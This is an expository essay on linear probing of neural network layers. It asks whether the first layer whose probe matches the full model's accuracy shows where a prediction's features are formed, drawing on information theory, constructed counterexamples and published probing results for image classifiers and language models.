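# Does the first layer whose probe matches the full model's accuracy localise the features behind a prediction?

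## What the claim says and how a layer is probed

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity, usually one layer at a time, to find out what it can recover there. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Probe accuracy tends to rise with depth, and often reaches the whole network's accuracy at some layer before the last. People commonly conclude that the features behind the prediction are complete at that layer and that the later layers add nothing essential. That conclusion contains three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

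### Layers, activations and the head

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, dog and lorry. Between input and output lies a series of hidden layers. A plain hidden layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, written h_k for layer k:

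h_k = ReLU(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k)

Training sets the weights W_k and the constants b_k.

The last step is the head, a linear classifier. It computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the final activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, so the head works well only if the classes are linearly separable in the final activations, meaning that flat boundaries can tell them apart. Training therefore strongly pushes the final layer to make the classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio point out that training does not directly push the earlier layers to do this, so any linear separability they have is a by-product.

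Many networks also have residual connections, or skip connections. A layer with such a connection outputs x + r(x), its input x plus a correction r(x). The running sum is called the residual stream, and what an early layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels or overwrites it. Most language models are transformers, which have residual connections throughout. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keep one residual stream per token, and apply the head to the last token's stream to score every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token.

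### The probe procedure

The recipe is short:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing done to the probe can alter it.
2. Run labelled examples through the network and record the activations h_k at layer k.
3. Fit a linear classifier, softmax(W h_k + b), to the labels. W and b belong to the probe alone. Fitting means choosing them to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class.
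4. Score the probe on held-out examples, which played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat for every layer, with a new W and b each time.
6. Compare each score with full-model accuracy, the share of the same held-out examples that the unaltered network gets right.

The first matching layer is the smallest k for which A_k ≥ τA, where A_k is the accuracy of the probe at layer k, A is the accuracy of the full model, and τ is the fraction of A that the probe must reach. The strict version sets τ = 1. Lowering τ either leaves the matching layer unchanged or moves it to an earlier layer.

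The probe appeals largely because it has the same mathematical form as the head, so it is roughly the head that the network could have had if it had ended at layer k. The fitting problem is also convex, so the search for W and b cannot get stuck in a local minimum. In practice, a "layer-k probe" may use only part of the information in layer k. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed, produce a few million numbers per picture, and a single probe on all of them would take up gigabytes. They therefore fitted their probes to a random subset of the numbers. For ResNet-50, another image classifier, they averaged each channel (one filter's responses across the picture) into a single number. Even so, the scores improved steadily from layer to layer, and probe error on ResNet-50 fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent after the last residual block.

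A probe described as linear may not be linear. Carpentries Incubator's *Explainability methods*, a programming lesson last updated in July 2024, probes each layer of the language model BERT and keeps the layer with the best score. Its code labels the probe a simple linear classifier but includes a hidden layer with a ReLU. Such a probe can learn nonlinear boundaries, so its success would not show that the head could have done the same.

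### The inference as people teach and use it

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the standard version of the claim in an undated explainer. Its example is a ten-layer network that identifies pictures of cats. If the probe on layer 7 is just as good as the one on layer 10, BlueDot writes, "this implies that the final 3 layers are redundant."

This compares two probes with each other, not with the full model. Suppose both probes get 88 per cent of the pictures right and the network gets 93. The probes' accuracies match, but both fall short of the model's, and the shortfall may come from the probes themselves (because of too few examples, say, or averaged activations). The comparison in step 6 is needed before concluding anything about redundancy.

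Richter and his co-workers do make this claim. In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021) use the gap between probe accuracy and the network's own accuracy to measure how far the problem has been solved by each layer. They call the layers after the probe curve flattens unproductive, and hence unnecessary. Their standard example, which also appears in *Size Matters* (Richter, Byttner and colleagues, 2021), is VGG16, a plain stack of layers, trained on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Probes from its eighth convolutional layer onwards score about as well as the model.

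In an earlier applied study, *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* (2018), Guo, Ye and colleagues probed a network at Alibaba and then tested the conclusion they drew. The network estimates how likely a user is to click on an advertisement, and has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 32 units. Fewer than one advertisement in ten got a click, so a model that always predicted "no click" would be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen clicked advertisement ranks above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The score rose from layer 1 to layer 3, and layer 4 did no better than layer 3. They inferred that layer 4 was less useful than the others. To test this, they retrained the network with layer 4 at half its original width, at double that width, and removed. The best test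 scores did not change.

This is good evidence that a three-layer network can learn the task, which may be all that matters to an engineer about to train the next version. It is weaker evidence about the probed network, because retraining can change every weight, so the three remaining layers need not compute what they did before. Engineers also could not simply have cut layer 4 out of the trained network, because the output layer takes 32 inputs and layer 3 has 64 outputs. They would have had to fit a new output layer to layer 3, and that layer would itself be a probe.

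The same reasoning appears in research on language models. In the preprint *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used probes on the last token of the prompt to study how LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, adds whole numbers. Yan compared probe accuracy with a fixed level rather than the model's own accuracy, taking held-out accuracy at or near 100 per cent as a sign that the model had formed "a clear and stable representation" at that layer. By this criterion, the model represents the sum from about layer 19. The accuracy of a probe choosing the sum from ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, stayed near chance through layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and then levelled off near 100 per cent.

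Two other measurements in the study make layer 19 look less like a definite location. Yan also applied the logit lens, a technique that feeds an intermediate layer's activations straight into the model's own head, as though that layer were the last. The correct answer never came top before layer 23, and for some problems not until the very end. The two tests are not equally hard, since the probe chooses among ten sums and the head among the whole vocabulary. Still, there is a stretch of the network in which a fitted probe can read off the sum and the model's own head does not yet rank it first. The other measurement concerned single digits. Between 500 and 509 only the last digit varies, and the probe could read it at layer 19, but probes for the last digit of any three-digit sum levelled off only after about layer 28. (Those probes had fewer examples to learn from, which may account for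 part of the delay.)

Yan softened the criterion in the version published in November 2025. In that version, near-perfect accuracy means only that a representation is "linearly accessible at that layer", and Yan writes that "decodability does not imply necessity".

*How Much is Left?* (2026) takes a similarly cautious view. It probes a language model for the number of tokens it has left to write. Probe error stops falling in the upper third of the network, and the paper describes the information as largely in place by the middle. But a probe that uses all the layers at once outperforms every single-layer probe, and the paper treats the information's location as dependent on the setup.

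### Three claims in one

The sufficiency claim, that a linear readout of the first matching layer is enough to do the task as well as the model does, is the closest to the measurement. *BlueGlass* (2025), which presents a safety framework and applies it to object detectors, interprets layer-by-layer probe scores this way, as a measure of "information sufficiency". It also states the assumption that the network represents the relevant properties as directions in its activations. It would count against the claim if the probe did worse than the model on new examples. If doing "as well" means more than getting the same number right, it would also count against the claim if the probe and the model had equal scores but made different mistakes.

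The localisation claim holds that the features the model itself uses for its prediction are complete at the first matching layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a gap in the procedure. Researchers train the probe separately, on the representations of an already trained model, and the probe's score does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov is mostly concerned with probes for side properties, such as a word's part of speech in a model that judges sentiment. The gap is easier to overlook when the probe predicts the same labels as the model, as it does here, because the model must use some features to predict those labels, but they may not be the ones the probe uses.

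BlueDot Impact's explainer gives the same warning, using the example of a model that screens job applications. A probe may show that the model can detect an applicant's gender, but this doesn't show whether gender affects the decision.

Two kinds of result would count against localisation. One is that erasing the features the probe relies on leaves the model's predictions unchanged, which would mean the model did not depend on them. The other is evidence that later layers compute something new that the prediction depends on. The matching layer would then have enough features for the probe to match the model's accuracy, but not all the features behind the model's prediction.

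According to the non-essentiality claim, the layers after the first matching layer can be removed without reducing accuracy. The obvious test is ablation, which means removing those layers or zeroing their contributions and measuring the effect on the output. A fall in accuracy counts against the claim, but the result depends on what replaces the layers. Attaching the original head directly to the matching layer tests whether the trained network can work without them. If a newly fitted probe replaces the head, accuracy on the original test data is the probe accuracy already measured, so the experiment adds nothing to the sufficiency claim.

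"Without loss" also has to be defined relative to particular data, because layers that make no difference on familiar data may matter on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) calls the layers before the plateau the extractor and the layers after it the tunnel, and hypothesises that the tunnel makes the network generalise worse to out-of-distribution data.

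How much this matters depends on what the layer is for. A monitor only needs a layer whose activations contain enough information for a probe to detect its target. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested linear probes on a model's activations as a way to detect harmful content with little compute. Such a probe is useful if it catches the content, even if the model never uses the feature the probe relies on. It must also keep working on the inputs it receives in use, which may differ from its training examples.

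Explaining a prediction by pointing to a layer requires localising the features behind it, and so does editing those features. *Probing* (Chowdhury and Bompilwar, 2024) describes an editing experiment on Othello-GPT, a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers changed the network's activations from a chosen layer onwards to encode a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on that board. The edit had this effect, which it would not have had if the network had not been using what the probes found.

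Removing layers from a trained network relies on those layers being non-essential, and accuracy falls directly if that inference is wrong. Dropping layers from a design and retraining, as Guo and colleagues did, is less risky because the new network may learn to compensate for what the old layers were doing.

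## What a matching probe proves by logic alone

If a probe matches the full model's accuracy, then a shorter classifier with that accuracy exists. Let f_k be the first k layers of the trained network, which map an input x to activations h_k = f_k(x), and let g_k be the remaining layers, including the head. The network's output is then g_k(f_k(x)), and the probe p_k is a linear replacement for g_k. If p_k(f_k(x)) classifies as many held-out examples correctly as the network does, then the first k layers and p_k together form a complete classifier that has fewer layers and is equally accurate on data of that kind. All of this classifier's weights are known once the probe has been fitted.

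A match therefore establishes the sufficiency claim that the first k layers and the probe together are as accurate as the full model on data like the test data, within sampling error. It doesn't show that the shorter classifier could have reached that accuracy if trained from scratch, because the first k layers were trained with the later layers on top of them, using an error signal that passed back through those layers. Guo and colleagues had to retrain their advertising model without its last hidden layer to find out how a shorter one would do.

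The match also does not show how g_k works. Fitting the probe uses only h_k and the labels, and the later layers affect the comparison only through the full model's accuracy. Suppose two networks have identical first k layers and equal accuracy, but their later layers work differently. Every probe up to layer k gets the same score on both, so if layer k is the first matching layer in one network, it is also the first in the other. A claim that is true of only one of the networks therefore cannot follow from these scores, and the localisation claim can be such a claim.

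### Information about the label cannot grow with depth

All the information needed for the prediction, in the ordinary sense of "information", is present from the start. The match therefore can't show when that information becomes complete, though a defender of the localisation claim might say it does.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y before anyone looks at anything. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a photograph contains a lion, it is at most one bit. The mutual information between a layer and the label is the amount by which knowing the layer's activations reduces that uncertainty:

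I(h_k; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h_k)

Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, with no second look at the picture. The data processing inequality then applies:

I(h_{k+1}; Y) ≤ I(h_k; Y)

Processing the input can keep or lose information about the label, but cannot add any. The input therefore has at least as much information about the label as any hidden layer.

The network's own prediction is g_k(h_k) for every layer k, including the input, so the activations at any one layer determine it completely. If "the features are complete at layer k" means that layer k determines the prediction, the first complete layer is always the input.

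In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this point to criticise probing in general. They assumed that the language model BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. In principle, one can then recover the sentence from the activations, so the inequality holds in both directions and the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We could therefore use a perfect probe to learn about language, but not about BERT.

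Their assumption has since been proved for a related class of models, those that process text from left to right. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with random starting weights and ordinary gradient descent, different prompts almost surely produce different final activations at the last token. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all token positions. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, and it can fail when the numbers inside the model are rounded.

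Image classifiers with ReLU can lose information, because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers, using a linear decoder on small patches. In seven of them, the share of the variation that the decoder recovered fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last (counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position). A linear decoder can miss information that is still there, so these figures don't measure mutual information. Still, one of the seven is ResNet-50, in which Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall almost steadily with depth, so each layer's input generally became harder to reconstruct there as the picture's class became easier to read.

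A network can make the class readable without losing information about the input. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an image classifier designed so that one can recover the input exactly from its last convolutional layer, and the classes still separate progressively with depth.

A probe curve rises, then, as the label becomes easier for a simple probe to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it easy to use by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. They say the printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let someone recognise the danger in time to run.

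"Sufficient" has to mean linearly accessible, because if the probe could be any function, every layer would be sufficient. The probe at layer k could then be g_k, the rest of the network, which has exactly the full model's accuracy. The first matching layer would therefore always be the input. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. That is sound advice for estimating mutual information, but following it fully in a search for a matching layer would lead to this same result.

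### Readings that can gain information

The inequality applies to complete layer states, where each state depends on the input only through the state before it. In practice, many probes use less than the complete state, and the information in what they use can increase from one layer to the next.

Skip connections are one way for this to happen. An ordinary residual layer doesn't cause it if the probe reads the running sum, since x + r(x) is a function of x alone. But a probe inside the branch that computes r(x) misses whatever the skip connection carries. Alain and Bengio built an extreme case, a 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with one long skip connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned the task, but their probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half. A layer after the skip connection rejoins can thus have far more information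 about the digit than a layer just before it. To read the complete state at the earlier depth, a probe would also have to read the copy of the input on the skip connection.

Probes on language models usually read one token position. Before the first layer, the activations at a position encode little more than the token itself. Attention then adds context by passing information between positions. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". A probe cannot determine the role from the word alone, but it may be able to from the word's activations after a few layers. The inequality still holds for all positions taken together.

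*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports what may be the same effect in a vision transformer that counts objects. Probe accuracy at the CLS token, an extra position that gathers information for the classification, rises sharply to above 90 per cent in the middle layers. The paper suggests that attention carries the count to the CLS token from the positions that correspond to objects. Yan's probes for addition read only the last token, so their accuracy may rise partly because information arrives at that position, and not only because information already there becomes easier to read.

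Averages behave similarly. Suppose the first layer has a filter that responds to bright pixels. Its average is the same over a chessboard as over a picture that is white on the left and black on the right. If the next layer responds to edges, its averages will differ, because the chessboard has many more of them. A probe on averaged activations could therefore separate the two pictures only at the second layer, even though the first layer's activations also differ before averaging discards their arrangement.

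### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing research needed a rigorous account of "ease of extraction". They knew of one possible attempt, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Its central idea is to fix in advance what the reader can do, and to count only the information that such a reader can use to predict better.

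The definition starts with a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. Each rule f takes the activations and returns a probability for every label. The family must also let the reader ignore the activations and give the same probabilities every time. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family can reach or approach:

H_V(Y | h_k) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[h_k](Y)]

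Here E is the average over examples, and f[h_k](Y) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. Write H_V(Y | ∅) for the same quantity when the reader sees no activations. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(h_k → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h_k)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers with a softmax, it is what a linear probe measures, because the average inside the formula is the cross-entropy that fitting the probe minimises. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes this connection explicit. Suppose two labels are equally common, so that a reader who sees nothing has one bit of uncertainty. If the best linear probe at some layer has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, the layer has 0.7 bits of linearly usable information. (Accuracy is a coarser measure, since it counts only whether the top-ranked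 label is correct. Two layers can tie on accuracy and differ in usable information.)

Mutual information cannot rise with depth because an unrestricted probe at layer k can compute layer k+1 and then apply any rule that a probe there could apply. A linear probe can't do this because the next layer is nonlinear, so a linear rule at layer k+1 is generally a nonlinear rule at layer k.

A single layer can raise usable information from zero to one bit while mutual information stays at one bit. In a constructed example, a layer has two activations, u and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product, uv. The layer determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit. But no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The best a linear probe can do under cross-entropy is ignore both activations and give each label a probability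 of one half, so the usable information is zero. The next layer computes ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(−u − v), which are (2, 0) or (0, 2) when the label is +1 and (0, 0) when it is −1. Their sum is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a linear probe can separate the labels perfectly, and the usable information is one bit.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, someone with unlimited computing power learns as much from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but for everyone else, decryption creates usable information. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is over wording, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and does not hold for usable information.

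A low score therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites nonlinear probes that recover the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. A high score, even a perfect one, shows only that some linear function of the layer can recover the information that accurately. The network's later layers may compute something else from it.

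### Same accuracy, different feature

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cows (label +1) or camels (label −1). In the training data, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Layer k has two activations, (2a, b). The feature a is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The feature b (not the probe's constant) is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. The rest of the network uses only b, the animal's shape, and classifies every training picture correctly.

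Many linear classifiers separate the two classes perfectly at layer k, and a probe fitted there could be any of them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss turns its weights towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that leaves the most room between itself and the nearest examples. That boundary is given by the shortest weight vector (w₁, w₂) that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

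The training data contain only two distinct points, (2, 1) for cows and (−2, −1) for camels, and both impose the same condition:

2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

The shortest vector that meets this condition is (2/5, 1/5). It gives (2a, b) a score of (4a + b)/5. The factor of 1/5 doesn't affect the sign, so the probe's answer is the sign of 4a + b.

| Picture | a | b | Probe score, 4a + b | Probe's answer | Network's answer |
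|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +5 | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −5 | camel | camel |
| Camel on grass | +1 | −1 | +3 | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | −1 | +1 | −3 | camel | cow |

The training data contain only the cases in the first two rows, as would a held-out set from the same source. The probe and the network both score 100 per cent on these cases. In the last two rows, the probe always classifies by the ground, while the network always classifies by the animal. The first k layers and the probe do form a shorter classifier, but it is a different classifier from the full network.

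The probe relies on a because a has larger values, which give more margin for the same weight. A feature's size in the activations doesn't show whether later layers use it. Training with Adam instead of plain gradient descent would also give a probe that follows the ground here, although Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam can lead to a different boundary. Adam evens out the step size across weights, so starting from zero it would give both weights the same value and a score proportional to 2a + b.

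In this example, one could still defend the localisation claim, because b is present in layer k and the probe has merely picked the wrong feature. That defence fails if b becomes linearly accessible only after layer k. Let layer k have three activations, (2a, u, v), where u is a coin toss and uv = b, as in the earlier example. The next layer computes b from u and v, and the network uses the result. The maximum-margin probe at layer k now gives u and v no weight and reads only a. It still scores 100 per cent, one layer before the feature that the network uses becomes linearly accessible.

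The invented example assumes that two features agree perfectly, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use features other than the concept's own with much less agreement. They assume a maximum-margin probe and a concept whose own features are enough for 100 per cent accuracy. The probe will still put weight on other features if those features also separate the labels among the examples closest to the boundary, even if they don't do so elsewhere.

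Probes that predict a number by least squares can make the opposite error and favour features that barely vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) traces this to how least squares sets the weights. When directions are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on each is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Dividing by a tiny variance turns a slight, accidental correlation into a large weight. A penalty on large weights reduces the effect but does not guarantee that the probe finds the direction the network uses.

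How often real probes read the wrong feature is an empirical question that more probing of the same kind won't answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that even inspecting the probe's weights is not enough, and that researchers have to intervene on the network.

### A class signal that moves

The non-essentiality claim can fail even when the probe reads the right feature. Let layer k have two activations, (s, n), where s is the label and n is an independent coin toss. The later layers swap the two, so the final activations are (n, s). The head takes the sign of the second activation, so the network is always right.

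A probe at layer k puts its weight on the first number and is right every time, so it matches the full model's accuracy. If we remove the later layers and attach the old head directly to layer k, the head still takes the sign of the second number, which at layer k is the coin toss, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. Fitting a new head to layer k brings accuracy back to 100 per cent.

The swap adds no information of either kind. It is linear and reversible, so any linear rule at the final layer has an exact equivalent at layer k, and the two layers have the same usable information. The probe curve is therefore flat from layer k onwards, just as it would be if the later layers did nothing. But usable information measures how well the best rule in a family can predict, and the old head is a single rule fitted to the final layer's arrangement of the activations, so it may fail at layer k.

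The same holds for any linear rearrangement, however many activations it mixes. If the later layers multiply h_k by a matrix R and the head then multiplies the result by W, the network computes W R h_k. Someone who knows R can calculate the replacement head, W R, without fitting anything. The later layers can then be removed, provided that W R replaces W as the head.

This limits what a failed removal can show. If accuracy collapses when someone cuts the later layers out of a real network and keeps the old head, those layers may have been computing new features, or they may only have been rearranging existing ones into a form the head can use. Yan found that a fitted probe could read the sum at an earlier layer than the one where the model's own head first ranked it top. Rearrangement would also produce a delay like this, though it may account for only part of the one Yan found.

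## Probe accuracy layer by layer in image classifiers

Image classifiers differ widely in how early a probe matches the full model. In some networks trained on small images in ten classes, probes come within a few per cent of full accuracy just over a third of the way through the network. In networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, probe accuracy often keeps rising until the last few layers. Where this happens, no early layer matches the full model, so we cannot use one to infer anything about the rest of the network.

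### No early match on ImageNet

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 at its input and after each of its 16 residual blocks (groups of layers that share a skip connection). Probe error fell from 99 to 31 per cent, and much of the fall came late. The error was still 76 per cent after block 7, 57 per cent after block 12 and 39 per cent after block 15. It rose only once, by one percentage point, at block 8, where the network shrinks its grid of positions from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14.

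No earlier block comes close to matching the last. Probe accuracy is 69 per cent after block 16, the last block, and 61 per cent after block 15, a ratio of about 0.88. So the last block is the first matching layer, even if the probes are compared with the last probe instead of the full model and τ is only 0.95.

Part of the rise may come from later probes having more inputs. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel into one number, which left 256 numbers after block 1 and 2,048 after block 16. For Inception v3, they instead gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen numbers, whether the layer had 4,000 or 426,320, and admitted that they had found no fair way to choose. Error still fell almost without interruption through the layers, which makes it less likely that the trend in ResNet-50 is a by-product of averaging.

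They also probed a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, before training it. With random weights, probe error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent deeper in the network, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. An untrained ten-class network gets about one digit in ten right, so these probes were far more accurate than the network itself. A probe's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the fitting of the probe itself and on nonlinear mixing in untrained layers.

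Probes on their 128-layer MNIST network revealed that a long skip connection had left the first half unused. The network was too deep to train without that connection. With it, the loss fell, which hid the problem. Any matching layer in this network must come after about 64 layers that contribute nothing, so finding the first matching layer doesn't even show that all the layers before it helped to build the features.

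### Early plateaus on small pictures

The best-known early plateaus come from *The Tunnel Effect*, in which Masarczyk and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 32 × 32-pixel images. The MLPs stack fully connected layers, the VGG networks stack mostly convolutional layers, and only the ResNets have skip connections. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which have ten classes each, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The table gives the first layer at which the probe's accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, exceeded 95 or 98 per cent of the network's final accuracy.

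| Network | Layers | Training data | First layer above 95% | First layer above 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

VGG-19 gives the clearest support for the usual inference. On CIFAR-10, its probe accuracy passes both thresholds at layer 7, and the remaining twelve layers barely improve it. This plateau resembles the one Richter and colleagues found in VGG16. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rises slowly between the two thresholds, so it passes them nine layers apart.

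None of these layers strictly matches the full model. If a network classifies 90 per cent of pictures correctly, a probe passes the 95 per cent threshold with 85.5 per cent, which means 14.5 errors per hundred pictures instead of 10. The layer numbers are also slightly unstable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the 95 per cent layer is 21 for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, 31 for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and 9 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100.

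### Depth, width and number of classes

If a task needs a fixed amount of processing, the plateau should begin at the same layer even when the network is made deeper. Masarczyk and colleagues found this pattern in the plain networks. MLPs of different depths all reached the 95 per cent threshold at layer 4, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 both reached it at layer 7. They concluded that a network allocates a fixed capacity to a given task, however much it has available.

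The ResNets fit this less well. ResNet-18 reached the threshold at layer 13, while the deeper ResNet-34 took until layer 20. Width had a smaller effect. Cutting the channels to a quarter delayed the threshold by one layer in both VGGs, two in ResNet-18 and four in ResNet-34. Doubling the channels also delayed it by four layers in ResNet-34, but changed nothing in the VGGs or ResNet-18.

The threshold came later when there were more classes. VGG-19 reached it after six layers for three of the CIFAR-10 classes, seven for all ten, eight for 30 of the CIFAR-100 classes and nine for all hundred. ResNet-34 reached it after 19 layers for three CIFAR-10 classes and after 31 for the full CIFAR-100, which left three layers after the threshold. The number of pictures seemed to matter less, since CINIC-10 has several times as many as CIFAR-10 and VGG-19 reached the threshold at the same layer on both.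 But class count can't be the whole explanation, because going from ten classes to five moved ResNet-34's threshold from 17 layers to nine on CINIC-10 and only from 21 to 19 on CIFAR-10.

The plain networks make the non-essentiality claim somewhat plausible, because a twelve-layer MLP appears to solve the task about as early as a six-layer one. But the probe only tests the ten classes, so the curves would look the same if the deeper network later computed further features that changed some of its predictions without changing how many were right.

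### Activations after the plateau

The activations keep changing after the plateau begins. Masarczyk and colleagues measured each layer's numerical rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary appreciably. They computed the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix, which give the amount of variation along each direction, and counted those above a thousandth of the largest. In the MLP and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the rank fell after the plateau began to about ten, the number of classes. In VGG-19, the activations for each class also became more tightly clustered, and the cluster centres moved further apart.

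In ResNet-34 the rank stayed higher and jumped at layer 29, the end of the network's second-to-last stage. In ResNets trained without skip connections, the jump disappeared and probe accuracy levelled off two layers earlier. Skip connections seem to account for part of the difference between the ResNets and the plain networks.

The paper's interpretation is that the later layers compress features that are already finished. That may be right, but compression discards directions, and a probe at layer 7 can use directions that are discarded before the head. The probe curve doesn't show whether it does. The later layers' weights also changed much less during training than the earlier layers' weights, yet resetting the later layers' weights to their starting values made the network much less accurate.

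### Nearest class centres and effective depth

Some researchers define the first adequate layer without fitting a probe. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, averaged a layer's activations over the training examples of each class c to get a class centre μ_c. They then assigned each example to the class with the nearest centre:

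predicted class = the c that minimises ‖h_k − μ_c‖

A network's effective depth is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a chosen share ε of the training examples. If no layer qualifies, the effective depth is the full depth.

The rule is a linear classifier, because the squared length of h cancels when we compare its distances to two centres:

‖h − μ_a‖² − ‖h − μ_b‖² = 2h·(μ_b − μ_a) + ‖μ_a‖² − ‖μ_b‖²

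So if the rule separates the training examples at some layer, a linear probe could also separate them there. The converse doesn't hold, because a straight line can separate two classes that form long diagonal clusters side by side, even when many points lie closer to the other cluster's centre. On training examples, effective depth is therefore a stricter test than linear separability.

Even so, Galanti and colleagues found that effective depth hardly depended on total depth once a network was deep enough. In their convolutional networks with eight or more hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-centre rule classified almost every training picture correctly from the eighth layer onwards. The pattern also held on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

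Their most revealing experiment used deliberately wrong labels. A ten-layer network trained on MNIST had an effective depth of 5 with ε = 0.01. When they replaced 2 per cent of the training labels with random ones, the effective depth rose to 10, the last layer. The network still fitted all the training labels, so it presumably used the additional layers to fit the wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where corrupting 10 or 25 per cent of the labels raised the effective depth from 5 to 6 with ε = 0.02.

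Classifiers at intermediate layers tended to cope better with the corrupted labels than the full network, so one of them could match or exceed the network's accuracy on test data. Later layers would still determine what the network predicts for the mislabelled training pictures, and a comparison on new pictures could miss this. The case is artificial, but it shows that some of a model's predictions can depend on layers after the one that matches its accuracy.

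In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) compared each layer with the network's own output and looked for neural collapse in the earlier layers. This pattern appears in the last hidden layer when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on the training data. The activations for each class gather around their centre, the centres spread out at equal angles, and the network comes to predict the class with the nearest centre. The study covered an MLP, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, each trained on five datasets.

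On MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the nearest-centre rule agreed with the network on every training picture well before the last layer. On CIFAR-100 it did so only in the final layers. Parker and colleagues take complete agreement to mean that all of the network's classification ability is present by that layer, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They measured agreement only on training pictures, which the networks had already learned to classify correctly, so agreeing with the network meant little more than agreeing with the labels. They leave tests on new pictures to future work.

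The layer at which the classes are "fully separated" depends on which aspect of separation one measures. On most datasets, the spread within each class stopped shrinking fairly early, and the nearest-centre rule stopped improving somewhat later. The angles between the class centres kept widening through the whole network.

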